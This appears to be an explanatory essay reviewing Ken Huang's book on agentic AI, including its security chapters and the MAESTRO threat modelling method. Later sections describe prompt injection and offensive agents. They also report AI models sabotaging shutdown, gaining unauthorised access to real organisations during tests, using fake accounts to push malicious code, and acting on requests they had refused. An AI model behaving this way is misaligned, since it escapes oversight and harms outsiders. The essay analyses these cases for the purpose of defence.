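# Ken Huang's "Agentic AI: Theories and Practices" and its security chapters

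## What is the book, and how does it describe AI agents?

*Agentic AI: Theories and Practices* is a twelve-chapter book about what AI agents are, how developers build them, how several agents work together and how businesses use them. Ken Huang, a specialist in AI security, edited the book and wrote or co-wrote every chapter. Springer published it in June 2025. Three chapters cover security: agents as attackers, agents as defenders, and the safety of agents themselves.

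An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools, with some freedom to decide as it goes. "Agentic AI" is the usual name for systems of one or more such agents.

Suppose an employee asks an agent for a refundable flight to Lisbon that lands before noon on Tuesday. The model turns the request into a short plan: search for flights, drop those that land too late, check the fare conditions, and book. The agent then calls a tool, in this case a flight-search service. Two of the flights it returns land in time, but neither is refundable. A conventional program would stop there unless its programmer had foreseen the case. The agent instead passes the result back to the model, which picks a next step, perhaps searching for Monday evening flights or asking the employee whether a non-refundable fare would do. The loop runs until the agent has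 a booking or stops without one.

Huang listed much the same components in *Building and Securing Intelligent Workflows*, an ITSPmagazine interview with the podcast host Sean Martin. He said an agent plans by breaking a task into smaller ones, has tools such as web search or a database, and acts through those tools. He contrasted this with business software in Java or COBOL, where programmers fix the logic in advance. He also guessed, in spring 2025, that an agent able to book someone's air travel might be two years away, partly because of security.

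The Lisbon trip could also be divided among three agents. One searches for flights, another checks the company's travel policy, and a third holds the payment card and books. The attraction of such a multi-agent system is that each agent has a smaller job and needs fewer tools. But the agents depend on one another's messages. If the searching agent wrongly labels a fare refundable, the other two may act on the mistake without checking the airline's page. The agents' goals can also conflict, since the cheapest fare may break the travel policy, so the designer has to decide in advance which agent prevails. Huang told Martin that, according to research, multi-agent systems do well at reasoning and at keeping to accurate, current information, but he didn't name a study.

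### Who made the book, and when

Huang heads DistributedApps.ai, a firm that sells training and consulting on generative AI. According to the author's note in his book, he also co-chairs AI safety working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit that writes security guidance, and is a core contributor to the list of top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, an open community for software security. A later biography, SC Media's *Ken Huang*, also lists him as co-chair of AIVSS, an OWASP project.

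Huang told Martin that he began writing the book "early last year", which puts the start in early 2024, and that he had already submitted the final draft. He expected publication in August 2025, but Springer published it sooner. The hardback is dated 10 June 2025, although SC Media gives July. A paperback followed in 2026.

Much of the text therefore dates from 2024, when companies were only starting to sell agents. But Huang kept revising it into 2025. The abstract of chapter 1 mentions Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, which OpenAI released in January of that year.

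The book has 407 pages, plus 38 of front matter, and is part of a Springer series on information systems. The publisher says it is for data scientists, IT managers, business analysts, graduate students, and chief information, AI and technology officers. The list leaves out security staff, which is odd given the book's editor and contents.

The book's twelve chapters fall into four groups by subject. The groups don't strictly follow chapter order, because the last security chapter comes at the end of the book, after the chapters on industries.

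| Purpose | Chapter | Authors | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1. The Genesis and Evolution of AI Agents | Ken Huang | 1–22 |
| Foundations | 2. AI Agent Tools and Frameworks | Ken Huang, Jerry Huang | 23–50 |
| Foundations | 3. Multi-Agent Coordination | Ken Huang, Jerry Huang | 51–97 |
| Economy and work | 4. The AI Agent Economy | Lisa J. Y. Tan, Ken Huang | 99–134 |
| Economy and work | 5. AI Agents and Business Workflow | Ken Huang | 135–166 |
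| Security | 6. AI Agents in Offensive Security | Jerry Huang, Ken Huang, Chris Hughes | 167–205 |
| Security | 7. AI Agents in Defensive Security | Jerry Huang, Ken Huang, Chris Hughes | 207–236 |
| Security | 12. AI Agent Safety and Security Considerations | Jerry Huang, Ken Huang, Krystal Jackson, Chris Hughes | 369–407 |
| Industries | 8. AI Agents in Banking | Ken Huang, Daniel Wu, Jyoti Ponnapalli, Grace Huang | 237–277 |
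| Industries | 9. AI Agents in Insurance | Bhuvaneswari Selvadurai, Ken Huang | 279–302 |
| Industries | 10. AI Agents in Healthcare | Ken Huang | 303–321 |
| Industries | 11. AI Agents in Robotics | Jerry Huang, Ken Huang | 323–368 |

Jerry Huang, of the University of Chicago, co-wrote six chapters and is the first-listed author of all three on security. Chris Hughes, of the company Aquia, also co-wrote the three security chapters, and Krystal Jackson, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the last of them.

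Three chapters cover security, and they take up 108 of the book's 407 pages, or about 27%. *AI Agents in Offensive Security* (Huang, Huang and Hughes, 2025) is 39 pages long, *AI Agents in Defensive Security* (Huang, Huang and Hughes, 2025) is 30, and *AI Agent Safety and Security Considerations* (2025), which covers the safety of agents themselves, is 39. The four industry chapters take up 130 pages. This is therefore a general book about agents with a large security component, and it explains how banks and insurers can use agents well before it covers how to keep agents safe.

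### What the opening chapters teach

Springer sells the full text, but the chapter abstracts and keywords are free to read. Readers can learn from an abstract which topics a chapter covers, but much less about its arguments or their quality.

The abstract of chapter 1, *The Genesis and Evolution of AI Agents* (Huang, 2025), defines agents as "highly autonomous, adaptive digital entities capable of complex reasoning and action". Huang had been more cautious in a December 2024 article for the CSA, where he wrote that the literature had no consensus definition and that he would not attempt one. The book's definition requires more autonomy than that of MIT Sloan, the business school, which counts even semi-autonomous systems as agents. MIT Sloan's definition fits the Lisbon example better, because the agent there may have to come back and ask.

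The definition also fits poorly with the eight types of agent listed after it in the same abstract: reactive, deliberative, hybrid, learning, cognitive, collaborative, competitive and domain-specific. In ordinary AI usage, a reactive agent responds directly to what it senses, much as a thermostat does, and does no complex reasoning. A deliberative agent keeps some model of its surroundings and plans with it, and a hybrid agent does both. These three types describe how an agent decides, while "collaborative" and "competitive" describe how it relates to other agents, and "domain-specific" describes where it works. A bank's fraud-detection agent could be hybrid, learning, collaborative and domain-specific at once, so the list is more useful as vocabulary than as a way to classify real systems.

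Along with the types, Huang gives a history of AI from early problem-solving programs onward and credits greater computing power and advances in natural language processing with making agents practical. Besides Operator, his examples of recent research include Stanford's Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. In that method, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of questions, and the researchers then train it on the reasoning that led to right answers. This trains the model to reason, but it needs much more than that to act as an agent.

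Chapter 2, *AI Agent Tools and Frameworks* (Huang and Huang, 2025), covers building agents and arranges the parts of an agent system in seven layers. The bottom layer holds foundation models, the large general-purpose models that do the reasoning, and the top layer is the "agent ecosystem". The abstract names only these two layers. The book's insurance chapter also uses a seven-layer architecture, as does MAESTRO, Huang's method for identifying threats to agentic AI.

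Most of the chapter's named examples are development frameworks. A framework is ready-made code that runs the loop of planning, tool calls and results, so developers do not have to write it for each agent. According to the abstract, the chapter compares AutoGen, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and AutoGPT in detail. CrewAI appears among the keywords and in the publisher's description.

Three of these frameworks organise work differently, as the Lisbon trip shows. With LangGraph, a developer lays the job out as a graph in which each node is a step and each edge leads to a possible next step. Each step receives a record of what has happened so far. The outcome "no refundable fare" could have its own edge, leading to a manager for approval. With AutoGen, the three agents would work things out by exchanging messages, and a person could join in. With CrewAI, the developer would give each agent a role, such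 as travel researcher or policy checker, and assign tasks to match. Codecademy's *Top AI Agent Frameworks in 2025* rates CrewAI as suitable for beginners and LangGraph as advanced, and recommends LangGraph for complex workflows that must keep track of their state.

Comparisons of this kind go out of date quickly. Huang told Martin that there were 50 or more open-source agent frameworks, and he had written one of his own. He also said that AutoGen and CrewAI came with a little authentication and no fine-grained access control, which left the security of the finished system to whoever built on them. The abstract of chapter 2 lists security among the challenges of using frameworks, along with compliance, scalability and data quality. The seven layers will probably stay useful longer than the product comparisons, because developers have to choose a model, supply it with data and connect it to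 tools whichever framework they use.

*Multi-Agent Coordination* (Huang and Huang, 2025), chapter 3, is the longest chapter in the book at 47 pages. It covers the problems that appeared when the Lisbon trip went from one agent to three: who does what, how the agents exchange information, and what happens when they disagree. It also covers maintenance, evaluation, and collaboration between agents and people.

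Researchers worked on these problems for decades before language models. In the contract net, a classic approach from 1980, an agent with a task announces it to the others, those that can do it send bids, and the first agent awards the job to the best bidder. Agents can settle disagreements by voting, by negotiating, or by deferring to an agent with the authority to decide. A single coordinator keeps order but becomes a bottleneck, and the whole system suffers if it fails. Agents that coordinate among themselves avoid the bottleneck, but the results are less predictable. The survey *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025), which covers applications from satellite systems to language models, identifies mixtures of the two arrangements as a promising direction. It lists scale, differences between agents and the way agents learn among the open problems.

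### The capability levels

The abstract of chapter 3 also mentions "capability levels" without giving their number or their names. Huang had published a scheme of that kind while he was working on the book. Huang (2024), in *From AI Agents to MultiAgent Systems*, the CSA article of 9 December, sets out eleven levels:

1. Perception and data processing: picking out features in images, text or sound.
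2. Reasoning and problem-solving: logical inference and solutions within set constraints.
3. Learning and adaptation: better performance over time.
4. Context awareness: adjustment to place, time and social setting.
5. Autonomy and decision-making: independent decisions in a changing environment.
6. Collaboration and coordination: work towards shared objectives, with ways to allocate tasks and resolve conflicts.
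7. Communication and interaction: interpreting intent, sharing information and negotiating.
8. Creativity and innovation: new and valuable outputs.
9. Ethical and value alignment: conduct that respects ethical principles and social norms.
10. General intelligence: human-like flexibility across many fields.
11. Self-improvement and meta-learning: improvement of the agent's own architecture and ways of learning.

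Other agents play little part in the first three levels. At level 4, an agent may share its surroundings with other agents and must be aware of them, like robots in the same warehouse. At level 5, its decisions may affect theirs, as in Huang's example of a supply chain with no central control. The multi-agent system becomes the main subject only at level 6. Huang proposes judging it by the team's efficiency, how well it copes when one agent fails, and the quality of cooperation. The only other level he names measures for is level 1, where they include recognition accuracy.

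Huang's levels have problems as a sequence. Collaboration, at level 6, already requires communication, which is at level 7. Ethical alignment is at level 9 and autonomous decision-making at level 5, although an agent that makes its own decisions needs to respect limits from the start. Real systems also do not gain these abilities in this order. A language model can produce a new story (level 8) while learning nothing lasting from its last hundred conversations (level 3). The levels work better as a checklist of questions to ask about a system, such as whether it learns, copes when a partner fails, and keeps within the rules.

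Chapter 3 probably contains this scheme or a similar one. The author, subject and months of writing match, and the chapter's keywords include "capability levels of agent". But the abstract does not show whether the book has the same eleven levels in the same order.

### Agents in business

The six chapters on the economy and on particular industries share a confident tone, and the abstracts for business workflow, banking and insurance all use the word "revolutionizing". *The AI Agent Economy* (Tan and Huang, 2025) treats agents as economic actors and examines how digital tokens can reward them, with three cryptocurrency case studies (Virtuals, AI16z and Terminal of Truth). *AI Agents and Business Workflow* (Huang, 2025) describes a move from fixed, rule-based processes to adaptive ones, and also discusses tasks that AI cannot take over. *AI Agents in Banking* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025)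 covers credit risk, fraud, trading and compliance, and presents "digital workers" as the next stage. *AI Agents in Insurance* (Selvadurai and Huang, 2025) follows a claim from the customer's first report to the payment. The examples in *AI Agents in Healthcare* (Huang, 2025) include TrialGPT, which matches patients to clinical trials, CRISPR-GPT, which helps to design gene-editing experiments, and AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of molecules and takes no actions of its own, so including it stretches the meaning of "agent". *AI Agents in Robotics* (Huang and Huang, 2025) covers humanoid robots, simulation and spatial intelligence, along with global competition and the effects on jobs. Huang has a commercial interest in this material. In the interview with Martin, he invited business leaders to commission an audit of which of their workflows could use agents, and mentioned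 a discount.

### Which agent protocols the book covers

An agent protocol is a shared set of rules that agents use to reach tools or exchange messages with other agents. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. In April 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. In the Lisbon example, MCP could connect the searching agent to the flight service, and that agent could use A2A to send its findings to the agent that checks the travel policy.

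None of the twelve abstracts or keyword lists mentions either of these two protocols. The abstract and keywords of chapter 3 do include "communication protocols", which a reader today could easily take to mean these two, but the phrase is much older than both and also applies to earlier protocols such as the contract net of 1980.

The book could have covered MCP, because MCP came out two months before Operator, which chapter 1 mentions. But Google announced A2A only about two months before the book's publication, when the manuscript was finished or nearly finished, so any mention of A2A would have been a late addition.

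Huang knew MCP well by then. He told Martin that it was gaining momentum and that an MCP server wraps a service's programming interface so that an agent can use it. But he mentioned it while discussing a list of threats that he and others were preparing at OWASP. When he discussed the forthcoming book, he talked about its chapters on attack and defence and did not mention protocols. The book may well discuss MCP somewhere in its 407 pages, but the public evidence supports only the claim that it covers agent communication in general terms.

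## What dangers do the security chapters identify, and what do they advise?

Chapter 6, the first of the book's three security chapters, is about agents that search a company's network for a way in. These agents can use the same planning loop as an agent that books flights.

### Agents as attackers

Offensive security means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points before criminals do. Specialists traditionally did this by hand. In chapter 6, Huang and colleagues argue that the work now benefits greatly from agents that can find vulnerabilities and simulate attacks on their own.

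Agents can also help with attacks that don't start from a flaw in the target's own software. In social engineering, the attacker tricks a person, for example with an email that appears to come from the finance director. Clumsy wording used to give many of these emails away, but an agent can write each employee a different, fluent message and answer the replies. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that other programs depend on and gains access to every company that installs it.

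The chapter includes code for two example agents to show how a reader could build them. BountyAgent looks for vulnerabilities and is presumably named after bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. DeepFuzz looks for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Its name suggests fuzzing, an old technique in which testers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and wait for a crash. The chapter's keywords include "adaptive fuzzing", in which earlier results guide the choice of the next inputs. The abstract gives no results for either agent.

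Outside the book, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure how well agents attack and defend real systems, and what that is worth in dollars. In June 2025, the AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, after reporting more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025).

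Criminals and spies soon began using AI in their attacks too. In July, according to the same article, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands during the attack. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude for an entire extortion campaign, from breaking in to working out how much money to demand. In September, the security company Check Point described hackers who used the tool HexStrike-AI to create agents that attack networks.

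That same month Anthropic detected a spying operation, which its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Smith (2025) in *Fortune*, the company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic is the only source for two of these cases, and it sells the model that the attackers used. But a Ukrainian government team and an unrelated security company reported similar attacks, so chapter 6's main warning is well supported.

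Chapter 6 assumes that a person picks the target and an agent carries out the attack. Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams (staff who attack their own company to test it), likewise describes agents carrying out attacks "on behalf of threat actors". This assumption has held up less well, since in 2026 several agents attacked outsiders whom nobody had picked as targets.

### Agents as defenders

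Large companies collect records of logins, downloads and network traffic in one place, and analysts work through the resulting alerts. In chapter 7, Huang and colleagues cover agents that do part of this work by detecting threats, responding to incidents and deceiving intruders.

Suppose an employee's account logs in from Lisbon and, ten minutes later, from Singapore. A detection agent flags the impossible journey, checks whether the employee uses software that disguises locations, and looks at which files the account opened. A response agent could then lock the account. To deceive intruders, the company might also put a fake payroll server on its network. Employees have no reason to open it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

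The difficult decision is how much the agent may do without asking. Suppose it reviews 10,000 logins a day, one of them malicious, and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If it locks every account it flags, it shuts out about 100 employees a day to stop one intruder. If a person has to confirm each lock, employees can keep working, but the intruder keeps access until someone responds. Huang and his co-authors call the balance between automation and human oversight "crucial". An agent should probably act alone only when someone can easily undo the action, so it could lock an account for ten minutes but not wipe a server.

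Huang was blunter in his ITSPmagazine interview with Sean Martin, saying that defenders "can never catch up" because there are so many AI risks and people lack the knowledge to deal with them. He said companies will therefore need defensive agents to keep pace with attackers. He then asked of these agents, "how do you trust it", but gave no answer. He expected companies to keep their existing security tools and add agents to them. When Martin suggested using agents to check other agents' work, Huang said that this helps, but that we can't yet fully trust a model as a judge.

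*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further than Huang. It argues that attacks by agents are inevitable, so defenders should build their own attacking agents to find the holes first. Both arguments depend on attackers getting faster and more capable, and the evidence from 2025 supports that. But mistakes are more harmful for defenders. An attacker's agent can fail 99 times and lose little, while a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's servers does the same damage an attacker would. There is therefore a strong case for letting agents watch and investigate, but a weaker one for letting them act alone.

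Governments have been warier. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced that on 1 May 2026 six national agencies from five countries released joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency, and its partners describe an agent that has broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record that investigators would need.

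The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly could hardly use chapter 7's agents, because an agent that reads every log and can lock any account has some of the most sensitive access in the company.

### Accidents, attacks and drift

In chapter 12, Huang and colleagues separate accidental failures from deliberate attacks. The travel agent might accidentally misread a fare table and book a nonrefundable ticket. In one kind of attack, called prompt injection, a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the traveller's card number elsewhere, and the agent follows it.

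Accidents and attacks need different tests. Testing the agent on a thousand ordinary bookings gives a fair idea of how often it misreads fares, but shows almost nothing about how it copes with an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Accidents can do just as much harm, though. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a small conceptual mistake by an agent with memory and tools can grow into an irreversible action.

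Goal alignment means that the agent pursues what its owner wants, not just what the instructions literally ask for. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime. Without any attack or malfunction, the agent turns off security updates because they require restarts.

An agent can also start out aligned and change later. Only the keywords of chapter 12 are available, and they include "motivation drift" and "representation drift" without definitions. Going by the words, motivation drift is probably a gradual change in what the agent tries to achieve, and representation drift is probably a change in how it encodes the world internally. For instance, an agent might still aim to buy a refundable ticket but now count some fares as refundable that it used to exclude.

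Later papers describe related problems more precisely. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as a change in the agent's governing objective that no authenticated source has authorised. An agent fixing a login bug is still on task if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it starts optimising unrelated database queries.

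This can happen without retraining. According to *Agent Drift* (2026), groups of agents drift while the underlying models stay the same, because their earlier outputs collect in shared memory and influence what they do next. A model that passed every test before release can therefore go wrong afterwards. For agents with long-term memory, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing unusual at any single step. In simulations it cites, behaviour diverged significantly after roughly 1,000 interactions, though the number could be very different in real conditions.

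The six agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objective with an approved version before it acts. This check would catch the agent that strayed from its task to the database, but not one whose behaviour has changed while its objective still matches the approved version.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which several models refused a malicious request in writing but later carried out parts of it, because the refusal did not end the planning loop. This problem has an easier fix, which is that the program around the model should treat a refusal as a command to stop.

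### What the safeguards could and could not prevent

Redundancy, one of chapter 12's main remedies, means having a second component to check or replace the first. If one agent misses 5% of bad bookings, and a second agent also misses 5% but errs independently, only 0.25% get past both. But two copies of the same model do not err independently. Both may misread the same fare table or follow the same hidden text, and then the second check adds almost nothing. A different model or a simple program that looks up the fare code helps more.

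Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input. Developers could prove that the booking code never charges the card without a manager's approval, and then no wording on a web page could get around that rule. Proving that the model will choose a sensible flight is harder because someone would first have to define "sensible" mathematically. A proof also applies only to the system the developers described, and the real one may be set up differently.

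A safe shutdown mechanism limits the damage but can't reverse it, for example by recovering money that has already left the account. It works only if someone notices the problem in time and the agent doesn't interfere. In one test, described in The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models*, Claude, Gemini and Grok models allowed shutdown in all 100 runs, but OpenAI's Codex-mini sabotaged it in 12. The shutdown mechanism should therefore be somewhere the agent can't access.

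Agents that work together need to verify who sent each message, and they can do this with cryptographic signatures. Signatures keep out impostors but don't catch a genuine agent's mistakes, so a wrong label on the Lisbon fare would arrive properly signed. Anderson argues more broadly in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents may be unsafe as a group even if each is safe individually. The spies whom Anthropic caught in 2025 took advantage of this. To get past the model's safeguards, they divided their campaign among sub-agents so that each part looked harmless.

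Embodied agents, such as robots, add to the danger. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* points out that a software agent usually has to persuade a person to act for it before it can cause physical harm, while a robot can cause that harm directly. Robots are also harder to shut down safely. For example, cutting the power to a robot holding a heavy load may drop the load on someone.

Governance determines who may deploy an agent, who approves its riskier actions and who is responsible for any damage. A written policy doesn't block anything by itself, so if it requires approval for payments over €1,000, the payment system has to reject unapproved payments above that amount.

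### Huang's advice on adopting agents

Huang sounded more cautious in the interview than in his book's business chapters. "If you don't have to use AI, do not use it," he told Martin. If a company does need AI, he would first try retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents, the model writes an answer from them, and a person judges the result. For business travel, this could be a tool that answers questions about the travel policy but can't book anything. If that isn't enough, he would have the company deploy a single agent and check that it pays for itself and stays secure before moving on to several.

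This is good advice, and it is more believable because Huang earns money from companies that adopt agents. Each step also removes particular dangers. Using a tool that can't make bookings avoids wasting money on bad ones, and using a single agent prevents agents from misleading each other.

He also wanted companies to adopt zero trust, which means checking every request, even from users and programs already inside the company's network. He argued that fixed permissions limit the autonomy that makes agents useful, so he preferred permissions that change with the circumstances. The booking agent, for example, might have access to the payment card only for one approved purchase. But constant verification is hard to keep up when a person does the checking, because a manager who has to approve 200 bookings a day will soon stop reading them.

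Huang said the business should justify each function of an application, and the team should then list the threats and rate them high, medium or low. Sometimes, he said, a company will just "bite the bullet" and take the risk. About a year later, the six agencies gave similar but stricter advice. Like Huang, they recommend starting small and extending an agent's autonomy in stages, and they suggest considering whether a repetitive, low-value task needs doing at all. But they tell businesses to keep agents away from sensitive work, whereas Huang would let a business accept a serious risk.

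### The tests that reached real systems

The incidents of 2026 tested chapter 12 more severely than the attacks of 2025 did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models connected to the open internet. They were also running without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Horne (2026) reports in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that one model uploaded malware, which ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

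In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

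That combines social engineering with a supply-chain attack, so chapter 6 named the right techniques. But the model targeted the developer, an outsider, while working on an exercise the testers had set, and no criminal had directed it to do so.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames failed operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. These findings support chapter 12's concern with goal alignment much more than the concern with drift, since the models seem to have kept their assigned objective and pursued it too far. A monitor that compared the active objective with the approved one would probably have found nothing wrong.

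In the four misconfigured tests, the best safeguard would have been an ordinary network that actually blocked outside connections, which would have stopped the models whatever their reasoning. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

The clean-up also bears on Huang's question about trusting defensive agents. Anthropic first used an agent to search for incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff discovered the gap in August only because they were gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, more than any human team could have read. The review found no further cases as serious.

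### What the chapters appear to miss

Chapter 12 recommends rigorous testing, but in these cases the tests themselves caused the harm. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, a problem the six agencies warn about too. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated. Neither the chapter's abstract nor its keywords mention this problem, although it weakens any argument that an agent is safe because it passed its tests.

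Permissions, identity and record-keeping are missing from the abstract and keywords too. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) comes with a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, beginning with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It would have saved the firewall logs in the agencies' example, because an agent that installs patches doesn't need to delete logs. Several of the other principles do have counterparts among chapter 12's keywords. "Interruptibility", for instance, matches safe shutdown.

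Huang knew about these controls. He told Martin that he had published an article on agent identity with the CSA and had written software to add fine-grained access control to AutoGen. The full chapter may well discuss the controls, but its list of 14 keywords omits them, though it includes two kinds of drift.

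## How does the book relate to MAESTRO and to Huang's other security work?

Huang's previous security book, *Generative AI Security: Theories and Practices* (Springer, 2024), covers AI that produces text, images or code, and has little about AI that takes actions.

In *Book Introduction*, an article for the CSA, Huang (2024) presented his book on generative AI security as a practical guide to current problems rather than a book about dystopias or existential risk. He began work in January 2023, and 39 experts took part as editors, authors or reviewers. Generative AI was changing so quickly that they kept having to rewrite, so he set a cut-off of 28 November 2023. He still expected the book's principles to stay relevant for at least a decade.

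The older book's ten chapters start with how generative AI works and its risks, then cover the security of data, models and applications, and regulation in the EU and seven countries. The last chapters are about day-to-day work, such as writing prompts for security tasks and choosing AI security tools. Only a few short sections cover agents. One describes ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, much like the agent that booked the Lisbon trip.

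Much of this still applies to agents, since every agent relies on a model that someone could attack. Both books also cover alignment, and the agent book's chapter on defence follows on from the older book's chapter on AI security tools. Jerry Huang, Daniel Wu, Grace Huang and Jyoti Ponnapalli worked on both books.

Agents differ from chatbots mainly in how much damage a mistake can do. An employee who gets the wrong refund rule from a chatbot can check it before paying for a ticket, but an agent with the same wrong rule may buy the ticket without checking. The agent book therefore covers safe shutdown, communication between agents, and robots, none of which appears in the older book's table of contents. The agent book has no chapter on regulation, though its banking chapter covers compliance.

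### What MAESTRO adds to older methods

Threat modelling is a structured way of listing what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and what to do about it. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is Huang's threat modelling method for AI agents. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the CSA's website on 6 February, four months before the book came out.

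Huang began with the shortcomings of six older methods. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An outsider who logs in as the employee is spoofing, and one who edits the stored fare rules is tampering. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but says it is too narrow to cover threats such as data poisoning, the corruption of data that a model or agent learns from or consults. He also says it is poorly suited to agents that act on their own and doesn't explicitly address how several agents affect one another.

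Of the other five methods, PASTA takes the attacker's point of view and ranks threats by their effect on the business, LINDDUN deals with privacy, and OCTAVE deals with risks to the whole organisation. Trike models who may do what to which asset, and VAST fits threat modelling into fast software development. Huang has much the same complaint about all of them, that they give too little guidance on threats specific to AI.

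The complaint is fair but somewhat overstated. A careful analyst could file data poisoning under STRIDE's "tampering", and supply-chain attacks existed long before agents did. But nothing in STRIDE directs an analyst to the training data, and it has no obvious category for an agent that does harm while following its instructions, or for collusion, as when several trading agents manipulate a market together.

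MAESTRO's reminders come from seven layers. The team looks at each layer in turn and asks what could go wrong there.

| Layer | What it covers | One of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The users, businesses and other agents that an agent deals with | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including AI security agents | An attacker feeds a security agent false data, so it misses real threats |
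| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker alters the monitoring data to hide an incident |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers and cloud services that run the agent | An attacker overloads the servers, so users can't reach the agent |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The code for building agents, such as LangGraph | A software library that the framework needs contains malicious code |
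| 2. Data operations | The databases and documents that the agent consults | An attacker steals private data |
| 1. Foundation models | The model that does the reasoning | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |

Huang lists about 50 threats, 13 of them in layer 7, but the lists are uneven. The seven threats in layer 6 all concern AI security agents, so that layer is of little use to a company that doesn't have any. Prompt injection, probably the best-known attack on agents, isn't named in any layer. It appears only later in the article, as a danger for chatbots that accept almost any input.

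### An attack that crosses three layers

Some of the worst attacks cross layers. Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat: supply-chain attacks, movement from one compromised part to another, gaining extra privileges, data leaks, and "goal misalignment cascades". In a cascade, one agent's faulty goal spreads to others. For instance, if poisoned data makes the searching agent favour one airline, the booking agent will favour it too.

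In his worked example, an attacker breaks into a container (layer 4), which is a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. The attacker then puts false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). That data poisons the next model update, which corrupts the model (layer 1).

Suppose this happens to the company with the travel agent, which updates its model every month using records of past bookings. Its security team could have prepared for the attack by following MAESTRO's six steps:

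1. System decomposition: the team sorts the system's parts into the seven layers and writes down what the agent can do, what it is for and what it connects to. The container goes in layer 4, the booking records in layer 2 and the model in layer 1. The team also notes that the container can change the records and that the records feed the monthly update.
2. Layer-specific threats: the team goes through Huang's list for each layer and keeps what applies. It finds a break-in at layer 4, data tampering at layer 2 and poisoned training data at layer 1. At this point these look like three separate problems.
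3. Cross-layer threats: the team follows the connections from step 1 and sees that one intruder could cause all three. Someone who gets into the container could mark thousands of non-refundable fares as refundable, and next month's model would learn the mistake.
4. Risk assessment: the team estimates likelihood and impact. Say it puts the chance of a break-in at 10% a year, and the chance that an intruder then reaches the model at one in five. The attack has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, but it would affect every later booking, so the team ranks it high.
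5. Mitigation planning: the team decides to patch the container software, take away the container's permission to change old records, and have someone check a sample of records before each update. If this cuts the chance of reaching the model to one in 50, the yearly risk falls to 0.2%, even if break-ins are as common as before.
6. Implementation and monitoring: the team makes the changes, sets an alert for unusual edits to the records, and keeps last month's model in case it has to go back to it. It repeats the analysis whenever the system changes, for example when the agent gets a new tool.

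MAESTRO is most useful here at step 3, because a team that stopped after step 2 might fix the container and never think about the model. But step 3 only works if the team got step 1 right. Many companies rent a model and never retrain it on their own data. The false records then can't reach layer 1, but they do harm sooner, because the agent may look them up for its next booking.

Step 4 is the weakest. Huang tells teams to use a risk matrix, but his article doesn't include one. The percentages above are guesses, and another team could reasonably guess ten times higher or lower.

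### Does the book build on MAESTRO?

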